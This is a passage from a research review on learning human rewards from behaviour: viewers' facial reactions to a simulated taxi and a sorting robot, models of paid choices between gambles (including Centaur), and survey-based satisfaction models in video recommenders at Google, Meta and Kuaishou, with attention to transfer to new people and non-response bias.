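There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three kinds of object, and the system starts by treating them as equally likely. Suppose the taxi hits a roadblock and, from the viewer's face, the network gives probabilities of 0.2 to +6, 0.3 to −1 and 0.5 to −5. The system multiplies the probability of each assignment by the network's probability for the reward that assignment gives to roadblocks. The probability that roadblocks are worth −5 rises from a third to a half. One face is weak evidence, but an episode contains many pick-ups and crashes.

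In the first test, the researchers held back one episode per participant and trained the network on the others. It ranked the objects significantly better than guessing (p = 0.0024), even without the hand-marked gestures (p = 0.02). It generally did badly on participants the researchers had also found hard to read. Some people may show little on their faces, in which case a better network would not help much.

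The second test used live reactions from ten new people. The taxi updated its probabilities as it drove and acted on the most likely assignment. It finished with a positive score in nine of the ten sessions. The three rewards add up to zero, so a taxi that hit each kind of object equally often would score zero. In seven sessions, the taxi's final estimate correctly gave passengers the highest reward. A random guess would be right a third of the time, and the chance of guessing right in seven or more of ten sessions is only about 2%.

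This is encouraging evidence that the mapping works on new people, but the test was informal. Because of the pandemic, the researchers recruited friends and ran the test in their own homes. The viewers were unpaid and had not driven the taxi beforehand, which probably made their reactions less informative, but as friends of the researchers they may have been unusually keen to react.

### From taxis to a sorting robot

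In the third test, the researchers applied the mapping to a task that was not in its training data. Fourteen of the original 17 participants watched a real robot arm sort objects from a table. The arm earned 2 points for putting a can in the recycling bin and lost 1 for putting anything else there. Each person saw seven of eight pre-programmed attempts.

The robot-arm task kept the same viewers, facial features and principle of paying by the agent's score, but it had a different scene, robot, reward size and pace of events. Viewers could see the arm reaching for the wrong object long before it dropped the object in the bin, so their reactions spread over more time than the network's window covered. Cui and colleagues therefore trained the network on taxi reactions to distinguish only gains from losses, instead of three reward classes. They averaged its output over each whole attempt, and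 then over all viewers.

The resulting ranking of the eight attempts correlated with the true ranking (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). The three highest-scoring attempts all involved a can, though another attempt with a can came sixth. This is good evidence that some of what the network learned about these people's faces carries over to another task.

The study does not show how much accuracy was lost in the transfer. The 0.70 comes from pooling many people's reactions to rank eight attempts, whereas the first taxi test ranked three kinds of object from one person's reactions. Pooling averages out individual quirks, so the sorting result could look better even if the network read each face less accurately. Measuring the loss would require training a second network on reactions to the sorting robot and comparing the two networks on the same attempts.

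The two tasks are also similar. In both, viewers watch an agent whose successes and failures are easy to see and affect how much money the viewers get. No test changed both the viewers and the task, since the live test used the same game and the sorting test used the same viewers.

### New people in later studies

Most later studies predict only whether a robot has made a mistake, not a full reward function. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people watching videos of human failures, robot failures and uneventful scenes. Their best model using OpenFace features recognised reactions to failure in new people with 60.6% accuracy. About 58% of the frames were neutral, so a model that always predicted "no failure" would have done nearly as well. Features from a camera worn around the neck raised accuracy to 65.8%.

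Models trained on 5% of a person's own recording reached 78.8% with OpenFace and 84.7% with the neck camera. This suggests that people's faces differ a lot and a short calibration could help. But the researchers drew the 5% at random from the same session, so training probably included moments from many of the reactions in the test. A calibration done the day before might help much less.

Models that read brain signals also do worse on new people. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) used a headband to measure blood flow in the front of the brain while people watched or controlled three kinds of agent. For people watching a robot, a model that separated good from bad performance had an F1 score of 0.72 on participants it had trained on, where chance is 0.50. (F1 combines the share of bad moments the model catches with the share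 of moments it flags that are actually bad.) On new people the score fell to 0.54, and calibrating the model with a fifth of the new person's data raised it only to 0.57.

In a follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used these recordings to help train a simulated robot arm. Adding the brain signal to the reward made little or no difference, but using it to adjust the estimated value of actions sped up learning. They had trained the decoder on the same group of participants, so this does not show that the method works on new people. They also acknowledge that their labels measure how well the robot performed, which may differ from what the viewer thought of it. Cui and colleagues used payments to try to make the two match.

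In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), electrical brain signals similarly sped up learning for nearly all of the 12 participants, but each participant again had their own decoder.

The most demanding test used new people and new tasks. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) trained a model on an existing set of facial reactions to robot errors in an assembly task, then used it live with 14 new people, who did a different assembly task and a packing task. When a face or a remark suggested an error, the robot paused and asked whether everything was going to plan. In the packing task, the system caught every error that participants noticed. Facial expressions triggered about 46% of these detections, and most of the rest came from participants reporting the error.

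A face model can be useful with strangers on an unfamiliar task, at least for deciding when to ask a question. However, the study does not report a false-alarm rate, which matters because a robot that asked after every movement would also catch every error. Participants did not mind the unnecessary questions, but an agent that treated each false alarm as a negative reward would learn from incorrect rewards.

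Facial expressions may be one of the better signals for transferring between tasks. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) cites earlier work that compared an assembly task with a negotiation and suggested that nonverbal signs of emotion transfer better than speech.

### Late, absent and changing reactions

A reaction helps only if the system connects it to the right event. In the taxi game, reactions tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Frowns and nods most often began about 1.5 seconds after the event. Matching reactions to events within a short window works well for viewers who have nothing else to do.

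Outside the laboratory, reactions can come much later. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. People reacted to 42 of its 43 errors, but the reaction came an average of 18.8 seconds after the error became visible, and the delay varied greatly. By then the robot might be several steps further on, in which case a system with a fixed time window would attribute the reaction to the wrong step.

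Smiles were again a poor indicator of errors. They followed 60% of the errors but also appeared in 62% of the interactions when nothing had gone wrong. Grimaces were more informative, occurring after 21% of errors and never otherwise. People also smiled at their companions and used their phones, so a system would first have to work out whether an expression was related to the robot. Cui and colleagues avoided most of this problem because their participants sat alone in a room, focused on the agent.

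Reactions can also change as errors accumulate. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (Liu, Parreira and Ju, 2025) studied 26 people talking to a robot that failed several times in a row. A model trained on part of a person's recording detected errors in the rest with 93.5% accuracy. When training included only reactions to the first error, accuracy on later errors was 74%. The first figure is probably too high, because the researchers shuffled the video frames before splitting them, which put nearly identical frames in both the training and test sets. Repeated errors may therefore explain only part of the difference between the two figures.

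### Do people react differently when they know?

Cui and colleagues told participants that they were recording reactions "for research purposes" and did not mention that a system would learn from them. Earlier studies had asked people to teach an agent with their faces, which encourages posed expressions. But the participants still knew about the camera, and the study had no comparison group that knew what the recordings were for.

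Users of a real product would probably find out that it reads their faces. Someone who notices that the robot stops when they frown may start frowning on purpose, and someone who dislikes being watched may keep a straight face. Both still want the same things but express them differently, so a network trained on unsuspecting viewers will misread them. Cui and colleagues warn that people could manipulate an agent this way.

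The packing task provides some indirect evidence. People took an average of 4.0 seconds to report an error to the robot that read faces and asked questions, and 6.7 seconds to report one to a robot that only waited for reports. Stiber and colleagues suggest that the robot's questions encouraged people to speak up sooner. But when people were slow to report an error, the face-reading robot often asked before they could, so the remaining reports would have been quicker on average even if nobody had changed their behaviour. A cleaner experiment would show everyone the same agent, tell only half of them that it learns from their faces, and compare how well one trained network reads the faces of the two groups.

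## Predicting people's choices between gambles with known payoffs

Cui and colleagues tied viewers' pay to the taxi's score so they could treat the score as a measure of what viewers wanted. Experimental economists have tied pay to results in this way for decades, and their experiments are the largest source of human behaviour with known rewards. In the biggest experiments, people choose between gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities, and researchers train models to predict the choices from the payoffs. Such a model could serve as the behaviour model in an indirect method, but the main studies did not attempt the method's second step, inferring unknown payoffs from choices.

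### How payment fixes what a participant wants

In 1976 the economist Vernon Smith set out induced value theory, which explains when an experimenter can decide what a participant will value. The experimenter takes something worthless, such as a coloured token, and promises to buy it back at a set price. Smith later compared a participant without such a promise to an investor considering Chrysler shares that give no claim on the company's earnings and assets, since neither has any reason to buy.

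Suppose x red tokens and y blue tokens together earn M(x, y) dollars. The participant gets satisfaction u(M) from the money, and the experimenter knows only that u rises with M. The rate at which the participant will trade blue tokens for red ones is the ratio of their marginal values:

[u′(M) · ∂M/∂x] / [u′(M) · ∂M/∂y] = (∂M/∂x) / (∂M/∂y)

The unknown u′ cancels. If red tokens pay $2 and blue tokens pay $1, anyone who prefers more money will trade as many as two blue tokens for a red one, whether rich or poor.

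This works only if participants always want more money and their pay depends on their choices in a way they understand. A fee for showing up does not count, because they get it whatever they choose. The pay must also outweigh everything else they care about during the experiment. Smith listed exceptions: making decisions takes effort, some people enjoy winning for its own sake, and some care about what others earn. A bored participant may click at random to finish sooner, and one who wants to please the experimenter may choose what they think the experimenter wants.

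In all these cases, the label "wants money" is incomplete. That does no harm if the other motives stay the same at deployment, because the model learns how people with those motives respond to payoffs. But someone who clicks carelessly for pennies may choose carefully when buying a car, and a model trained on the careless clicks would underestimate how much the choice of car reveals about what they want.

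Payment determines how people rank guaranteed amounts, but not how they should rank gambles. Suppose a participant takes a guaranteed $5 over a 50% chance of $11, which is worth $5.50 on average. They may have misjudged the odds, or they may care less about the second five dollars than the first. The cancellation above doesn't help, because u′ can differ between the outcomes. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to include caution in the reward function or in the behaviour model. Paying in lottery tickets, which Filan mentioned, is one attempt to avoid this decision.

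For some pairs of gambles the ambiguity disappears. Gamble A pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. Gamble B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities 0.1, 0.05 and 0.85. A is at least as likely as B to pay any given amount or more, so economists say that A stochastically dominates B. Anyone who wants more money should take A, however cautious they are, so a person who takes B has either made a mistake or wants something besides money.

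### A large dataset of online choices

The largest of these datasets is choices13k. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) first presented it, with over 240,000 judgments on more than 13,000 choice problems. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) reports that 14,711 people each faced 20 problems, or about 20 people per problem, and chose ten times in each. They earned 75 cents plus a bonus that depended on one randomly selected choice.

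Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used 9,831 of the problems to compare theories of choice. Many classic theories give gamble A, with payoffs xᵢ and probabilities pᵢ, the value

V(A) = Σᵢ u(xᵢ) π(pᵢ)

where u describes how people value money and π describes how they weigh probabilities. The Boltzmann formula then turns the values of the two gambles into choice probabilities. Economists usually propose a specific curve for u and π. Peterson and colleagues let neural networks learn the curves, trained them on about 9,000 problems, and tested them on the rest.

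When the network learned only u, it correctly predicted which gamble most people preferred in 81.4% of problems. Learning π as well raised this to 82.3%. An unconstrained network, which received both gambles and directly output a choice probability, reached 84.8%. Letting the value of one gamble depend on the other reduced prediction error the most.

That dependence makes it harder to interpret the model's values as a reward function, which normally gives an outcome the same number whatever the alternatives are. Peterson and colleagues also built a simpler model that predicted almost as well (84.2%) by switching between two curves for u, depending on the problem. One curve treats gains and losses symmetrically, and the other gives losses more weight. People may mind losses more in some situations, or they may want money throughout and the switching is a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument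 applies here too, since both explanations predict the same choices. An indirect method that uses the payoffs as labels assumes the second explanation.

Theories written by psychologists and economists predicted choices better than the neural networks when training data were scarce, but worse when data were plentiful. Bourgin and colleagues had combined the two by training a network first on choices simulated from a psychological theory, then on real choices. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games and again found that a neural network predicted people's choices better than the leading theories.

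Most of the gamble results concern the share of people who choose each option, but reward inference usually concerns one person. Individual choices are much harder to predict than averages. When Peterson and colleagues adapted their switching model to individuals, its mean squared error on new choices was 0.058, a modest improvement on the 0.063 of a standard theory.

### From the laboratory to the internet

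If a network has learned how people choose between gambles, its predictions should also hold for other people facing the same kind of gamble. Thomas and colleagues tested this with two smaller laboratory datasets. The main one, CPC15, contains choices made by 446 students at two Israeli universities between gambles in 150 problems. Each student made 750 choices and received a show-up fee plus the earnings from one randomly selected choice, on average 45 shekels.

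CPC15 is too small to train a neural network from scratch, so Thomas and colleagues first trained on simulated choices and then on the students' choices. The simulated choices came from BEAST, a psychological model that combines a gamble's average payoff with several kinds of mental simulation. They also trained networks on choices13k, with and without first training on the simulated choices. For comparison, they tested BEAST itself and a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, which they gave extra features based on psychological research.

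The table shows mean squared errors, multiplied by 100, on problems held back from training.

| Model | Laboratory test problems | Online test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Network, laboratory data | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| BEAST, laboratory data | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Random forest, laboratory data | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Network, online data only | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Network, BEAST simulations then online data | 1.38 | 1.00 |
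| Network, laboratory data plus noise model | 1.43 | 1.53 |

An error of 0.53 means that predictions typically miss the true share of people choosing a gamble by about 7 percentage points, and an error of 2.77 means about 17. The laboratory network was the best model for other laboratory problems but the worst for online ones. The networks trained on far more online data did better online than in the laboratory. More data of the same kind would not have fixed this, because laboratory and online participants behaved differently.

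The random forest transferred much better than the laboratory network, though both had learned from the same students' choices. Part of the network's large error must therefore come from the network itself or its BEAST simulations, not only from differences between the participants.

### Adding noise to the laboratory model

To find out how the groups differed, Thomas and colleagues compared the two networks' predictions on the same gambles. The networks disagreed most when one gamble was clearly better. The choices themselves show the same pattern. In 95% of laboratory responses to problems with a dominated gamble, between 84% and 100% of people chose the better one. Online, the range was 62% to 97%.

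Online participants seemed to choose less reliably, so Thomas and colleagues added two kinds of noise to the laboratory network. They assumed that some share g of participants guess, while the rest choose like the students but less consistently. If the laboratory network predicts that a share p of people will choose gamble A, the adjusted prediction is

g × 0.5 + (1 − g) × σ(f × log(p / (1 − p)))

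where σ turns log odds back into a probability and f is a number below 1 that pulls it towards 50%. In the Boltzmann formula, multiplying the log odds by f is the same as multiplying β by f, so this is close to refitting a demonstrator's rationality level.

The best fit was g = 0.276 and f = 0.624. Suppose the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose A. The factor f lowers this to 86%, and including the guessers lowers it to 76%.

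This adjustment, which uses only two numbers, reduced the error on online test problems from 2.77 to 1.53. That closes 84% of the gap to the network trained only on online data, or 70% of the gap to the network that also used the BEAST simulations. The same adjustment raised the error on laboratory problems from 0.53 to 1.43, so it is useful only if we know which population made the choices.

The repair also needed labelled choices from the new population, because Thomas and colleagues fitted g and f on the online training data. They used more than 11,000 problems but probably didn't need so many, since their estimate of g had a standard deviation of only 0.0015. If the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, as it usually does, a hundred problems would give about 0.016. That would still be enough to estimate g to within a few percentage points if the noise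 model is right.

The average choices don't show whether 27.6% of online participants always guessed, because they would be the same if everyone guessed 27.6% of the time. The difference matters a lot when inferring what one person wants, because each choice reveals a little about someone who only sometimes guesses, but no number of choices would reveal anything about someone who always does.

The data also don't show why online participants were noisier. They earned less, had no experimenter in the room, lived in a different country and saw fewer rounds of feedback. They might have wanted the money but chosen badly, in which case they need a different behaviour model. Or they might have wanted to finish quickly, in which case the payments didn't determine their goals and the reward labels were wrong. Thomas and colleagues add that laboratory participants often ignore instructions too, and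 that online workers did better than them on one attention test, so the laboratory choices are an imperfect standard for comparison. Paying otherwise similar groups different amounts for the same gambles would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Training on many experiments at once

A model trained on a single kind of choice cannot learn how people's behaviour varies between tasks. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem by training a model called Centaur on data from 160 psychological experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They wrote out each participant's session in words, including the instructions, the choices and any feedback. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the participant's responses.

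Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. One replaced a story about spaceships looking for treasure with a story about magic carpets. Another added a third option to a task where people learn by trial and error which option pays best. Centaur had trained on versions with two options and with more than three, but not with three. The last used logical reasoning problems, a kind of task absent from the training data.

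The table gives the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the choices people made. A value of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and a value of 0.58 to 56%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
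| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur scored best in every comparison in the table, and Binz and colleagues report good results on six further kinds of experiment. The gap is largest for the task with three options, but that comparison overstates Centaur's advantage. The cognitive model used settings fitted to a two-option task and did little better than random guessing, which would score 1.10. Eckstein and colleagues found that fitted traits change between tasks, which suggests why those settings worked poorly.

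None of these tests isolated the effect of pay or recruitment, which may have caused the trouble with gambles. Binz and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their participants came from rich Western countries, and that the data include little about how individuals differ. Centaur's accuracy with people may not extend to other kinds of demonstrator. In an experiment on economic games, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%.

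### Does Centaur respond to the payoffs?

Centaur receives a participant's earlier responses, and people's next choice is often predictable from their last few. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much Centaur relies on such patterns. They made three changes to its input on the four tasks where it had predicted people best: deleting the instructions, deleting everything except the choices, and replacing the instructions with an order to always answer "J".

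Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks when given no instructions or the false ones, and on two tasks when given only the list of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand the instructions and exploits superficial statistical cues. They cite a similar result by Xie and Zhu, who removed crucial information from the instructions.

The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it uses the text. Deleting the instructions also left in the description of what participants did, which is often enough to guess the task. But the results show that a high score on these tasks is poor evidence that Centaur has learned how people respond to goals.

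That weakness could make an indirect method fail. Suppose a participant has pressed J in nine of the last ten rounds. A model that predicts J just because the participant usually presses it will usually be right, whatever J pays. If a researcher then hides the payoffs and searches for those that best explain the behaviour, nearly all payoffs will fit equally well, because changing them hardly changes the model's prediction. The model's predictions need to change with the payoffs as people's choices do. Researchers could test this by keeping the history of choices fixed, changing the stated payoffs and comparing the model's predictions with what people choose.

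Others object that Centaur is not a model of the mind. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they still describe the collection of experiments behind Centaur as a valuable resource. Musslick (2025) argues that a simulator doesn't have to explain how the mind works, just as AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. But a simulator does have to reproduce the patterns that experiments find, including in new settings, and Musslick concludes that Centaur is not yet reliable enough.

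Musslick's standard is more relevant to reward inference, which needs accurate predictions under many possible rewards but no theory of the mind. Binz and colleagues offer some evidence on this point. They had Centaur simulate three experiments, giving it its own earlier choices instead of people's. In one, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In another, its runs showed a mixture of learning strategies similar to people's.

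The difference in memory could still matter. Suppose a participant forgets that an option paid well and stops choosing it. Under a behaviour model that assumes perfect recall, this would count as evidence that they no longer want what the option pays.

### Recovering the payoffs

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) distinguishes models that predict people's decisions from models that infer what people want from their decisions. Peterson, Thomas, Binz and their colleagues all tested prediction. In Shah and colleagues' gridworld experiments, the method that predicted behaviour best recovered almost none of the reward, so predicting behaviour well is not enough to infer rewards.

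Paid choices would make it easy to test how well rewards can be inferred from behaviour, because the experimenter could hide the payoffs from the observer. Suppose participants choose between gambles that pay in red and blue tokens. They know which colour is worth more, but the observer has to work it out. In one problem, the laboratory model predicts that 95% of people will choose the first gamble if red is worth more, and 5% if blue is. After seeing one person choose it, an observer who trusts that model will favour red by 19 to 1. For an online participant, the noise-adjusted figures are 76% and 24%, which support odds of only about 3 to 1. An observer using the laboratory model would usually pick the right colour in both groups, but would be far too confident about online participants and could be badly misled by a single random choice.

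## Predicting viewers' satisfaction in recommender systems

Several video platforms ask a small share of their viewers to rate videos, train a model to predict the ratings from viewing history and context, and use the predictions to choose recommendations for everyone. This is a direct method on a very large scale, in which the behaviour is a person's viewing history and the label is their rating of a video. But a platform can't decide what its viewers want, as an experimenter who pays people for points can decide what the points are worth. The ratings are only what viewers reported, and nobody can check them against the true reward because nobody knows it.

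YouTube describes such a system on its blog. The company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts time spent watching videos they rate four or five stars as "valued watchtime". It has also trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. YouTube's help pages list these surveys among the signals it uses to recommend videos.

### From a survey answer to a reward

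In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google (2021) give a more detailed account of how predicted ratings can be included in a reward. They tested their method on a large commercial platform that they do not name. An updated version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025), reports the same results.

The platform surveys all users at the same rate, asking them to rate an item from their recent history from one to five. About 2% of surveys get an answer, so only about one interaction in thousands has a rating. The researchers wanted ratings because engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, is an unreliable sign of satisfaction. In more than two million rated interactions, people who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item, but people who had finished the same share of an item often gave very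 different ratings.

The system has two connected neural networks. The first chooses recommendations. It condenses a user's history and context, such as the time of day, into a list of numbers called the user state, and gives each available item a probability of being recommended. The second, the imputation head, predicts from the user state and the item how likely the user is to give a rating of four or five. The imputation head learns only from rated interactions. Its training does not change the user state, which the first network learns to produce using far more data.

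Let e be the engagement reward for an interaction and p the predicted probability of a high rating. The reward for recommending the item is then

r = e × p if p > 0.75, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose e is the number of minutes watched. Ten minutes with p = 0.9 give a reward of 9, while ten minutes with p = 0.7 give a reward of 0. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, makes each recommendation more or less likely depending on the discounted rewards that followed it. When the researchers multiplied e by p without the threshold, unsatisfying engagement fell but satisfying engagement did not rise significantly.

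Engagement still matters a lot in this formula. An hour of viewing with p = 0.8 scores 48, about five times as much as ten minutes with p = 0.95. The Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being, although YouTube says it optimises for satisfaction. A platform could use satisfaction predictions in this way and still strongly favour long viewing, but the formula doesn't show whether YouTube does.

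The threshold may also prevent the recommender from learning from people who rate strictly. In offline tests, the user state alone predicted ratings as accurately as all the information about the item did, possibly because some people rate generously and others strictly. If the model never gives a strict rater a probability above 0.75, nothing that person watches receives a reward.

### Results with real users

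Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues ran an A/B test for over a month, randomly assigning users to the new recommender or to one trained on engagement alone. The new recommender increased five-star ratings by 0.48% and reduced one- and two-star ratings by 1.89%. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals fell by 3.03%, although the researchers had not trained the imputation head on any of these signals. The effects are small, but the researchers changed only one of several components that propose items, and a separate model made the final selection.

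Since ratings are rare, the researchers also used another model to predict a rating for every item that people engaged with. By this measure, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. They call these predicted ratings "ground truth", which is misleading because both models can make the same mistake if people who ignore surveys feel differently from those who answer. The likes and dislikes are better evidence because they don't depend on a model of survey answers.

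### Current practice at Meta and Kuaishou

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system for short videos. Meta asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests and trains a small model to predict the answers, using the main ranking model's existing predictions as inputs. Videos with high predicted scores get a modest boost in the ranking, and those with low scores move down.

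The model identified matching videos with 71.5% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for Meta's previous rules. Its precision was 63.2%, so viewers disagreed with more than a third of the matches it predicted. Even so, in an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Meta also uses the predictions as training labels for models that select candidate videos, so the survey model's errors can spread to earlier stages of the system.

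*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou that had even fewer answers to learn from. The platform shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of views, and people click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, so at most one view in 10,000 gets an answer. Part of the network learns to rank videos by questionnaire answers, and training pushes the main ranking model towards the same preferences. In a seven-day test in two parts of the platform, satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. *DrEM*, published in August 2026, still uses this model as a production-grade baseline.

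### People who do not answer

A low response rate makes the data scarce, and it also biases the data if people who answer feel differently from people who don't. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues found that the response rate rose with the satisfaction score. A model trained on the answers will therefore tend to overestimate how satisfied people are.

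They corrected for this with inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to answers from people who rarely respond. Let x stand for what the platform knows about the user, the item and the context. A second part of the model estimates P(answer | x), the probability that this user answers this survey, and training minimises

Σ [1 / P(answer | x)] × (prediction loss for that answer).

Suppose commuters answer 1% of surveys and evening viewers answer 4%. Each commuter's answer gets a weight of 100 and each evening viewer's a weight of 25, so both groups count in proportion to the number of surveys they saw. The researchers capped very large weights to stop a few unusual respondents from dominating the training, but capping leaves some of the bias in place.

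The weighting reduced prediction errors for people who were unlikely to answer, without increasing them for others. In a live test, unsatisfying engagement fell overall. It fell most in the groups of users with the lowest response rates, below 0.84%, but rose slightly in the group with the highest, between 2.6% and 4.8%. The researchers had assigned users to groups at random, so chance may explain some of the differences in response rate.

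But weighting does not help if satisfied people answer more often than dissatisfied people with the same x. Suppose 1,000 commuters see a survey and half of them liked their video. If 3% of the satisfied and 1% of the dissatisfied answer, the platform receives 15 good ratings and 5 bad ones. The overall response rate is 2%, so every answer gets a weight of 50, and the weighted estimate of the share who were satisfied is still 75% instead of 50%.

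The later reward system's published training formula includes no weights for non-response. Since most ratings were high, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues gave low ratings three to five times as much weight, then rescaled the predictions to match the proportion of each rating in the responses. The extra weight helps the model recognise dissatisfaction, but the proportions are still those of people who respond. YouTube holds back some survey responses to test its predictions, but a model could predict all of those correctly and still be wrong about people who never respond.

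The size of the remaining error is hard to know. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) studied a major American election survey in which 33–38% of people took part, far more than the 2% in the Google studies. Correcting for non-response that depends on what people would have answered changed the results for life satisfaction much more than for another question. A platform therefore can't assume that a correction measured on one question will apply to another.

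Meta uses weights too. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues weighted answers by traits such as age group, region and past activity until people who answered differed only slightly in these traits from people who didn't. The two groups could still differ in unmeasured traits, such as mood. Meta lists reducing bias in survey sampling and delivery as future work. In *USM* (2024), reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57% after a platform launched a survey model with a bias correction. These figures are for the whole model, so they don't show how much the correction contributed.

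The timing of a survey can exclude people as well. Kuaishou shows its survey only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so people who skip a video immediately are never asked to rate it. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their surveys whether or not people had skipped the video.

Non-response can also distort an A/B test, because users are assigned to groups at random but still choose whether to answer. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) proposes corrections for cases where a new version changes who responds. This may have happened at Kuaishou, where the new model raised the rate of questionnaire feedback by 1.6% and 1.7% in the two parts of the platform. Satisfied answers increased by less than that, so some of the apparent gain in satisfaction could come from a change in who answered.

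### Recommendations that change their own training data

A platform can collect ratings only for videos that people have watched, and the recommender strongly influences what they watch. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) addresses a related problem at YouTube, where the training data contained feedback only on recommendations from earlier versions of the system. It weights each record by the probability that the new recommender would show the item, divided by the probability that the old one would. If the old recommender showed a cooking video 10% of the time and the new one would show it 20% of the time, the record counts double.

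Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues use this correction to train the recommender but not the imputation head. The imputation head's predictions may therefore be least reliable for videos that the old recommender rarely showed.

New ratings can correct some of these errors. Suppose the model overestimates how much people will like a misleadingly titled video. The recommender shows it more often, some viewers receive surveys, and their low ratings lower the prediction. Schwarzer and colleagues had no source of new labels when their robot arm explored states where the predicted reward was too high.

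Underestimates are harder to correct. If the model gives a video a probability of 0.6 when the true figure is 0.9, the video receives no reward under the threshold rule. The recommender then shows it less often, so fewer people can rate it and the error may persist. Other parts of the platform, such as search, can still bring the video some viewers.

The recommender can also change the viewers. After a month of mostly football videos, a person has a different viewing history and may rate the next match differently. The usual response is to retrain the model often. In the month-long Google test, new interactions entered the training data within 24 hours. Li and colleagues update their model as questionnaire answers arrive, because they expect a fixed model to go out of date quickly. Neither group tested a model that stopped learning, so their results don't show how quickly its predictions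 would become less accurate.

In the Google test, one change to the recommender increased the number of proposed items with a predicted satisfaction of at least 0.9, but five-star ratings rose by only 0.48%. This suggests that a single change alters what people see only slightly within a month. A platform that makes many such changes over several years could shift viewing much further, and short tests would not show the total effect.

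### What a rating measures

The label also depends on which question the platform asks. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions: how likely people were to return for similar posts, whether the video matched their interests, and whether it was worth their time. Each question received between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers across 18 countries. When they averaged each user's answers within a type of content, answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with answers about time and 0.58 with answers about interests. These correlations are strong, but a recommender trained on one question would still favour different videos from one trained on another.

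Only the question about returning clearly improved predictions of whether people came back the next day, raising accuracy from 78% to 83%. Bakhshi and colleagues treat this as a reason to use the question in recommendations, and it is a good one if the aim is to keep people on the platform. But returning is weaker evidence that people benefited, because they can return out of habit to something they would rather watch less. The researchers acknowledge that next-day returns and a 14-day test do not establish longer-term value for users.

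Attempts to improve the labels have the same problem. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) added a correction for biased satisfaction labels to Li and colleagues' model and found gains in retention, watch time and actions such as likes and follows. It concludes that the correction brings the system closer to users' true satisfaction. However, platforms introduced questionnaires because watch time and likes are imperfect measures of satisfaction, so gains on those measures are weak evidence that the corrected labels are more accurate.

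## Why training and deployment must match

Video platforms retrain their satisfaction models often because they expect viewers to change. In Thomas and colleagues' gambling study, a model trained on students made large errors about online workers. With any method that learns from labelled pairs, the people it serves will differ from the people it was trained on. The damage to the inferred rewards can be severe or negligible, depending on what the method has learned from its examples.

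### What a direct method learns

Let b be a recorded behaviour and s a state whose reward the network has to predict. In training, the same b can come with different rewards, because people with different goals sometimes act alike. Let m(b, s) be the average reward of s over all the training cases with behaviour b. If the network predicts f, its expected squared error is

E[(f − r(s))² | b] = (f − m(b, s))² + Var[r(s) | b].

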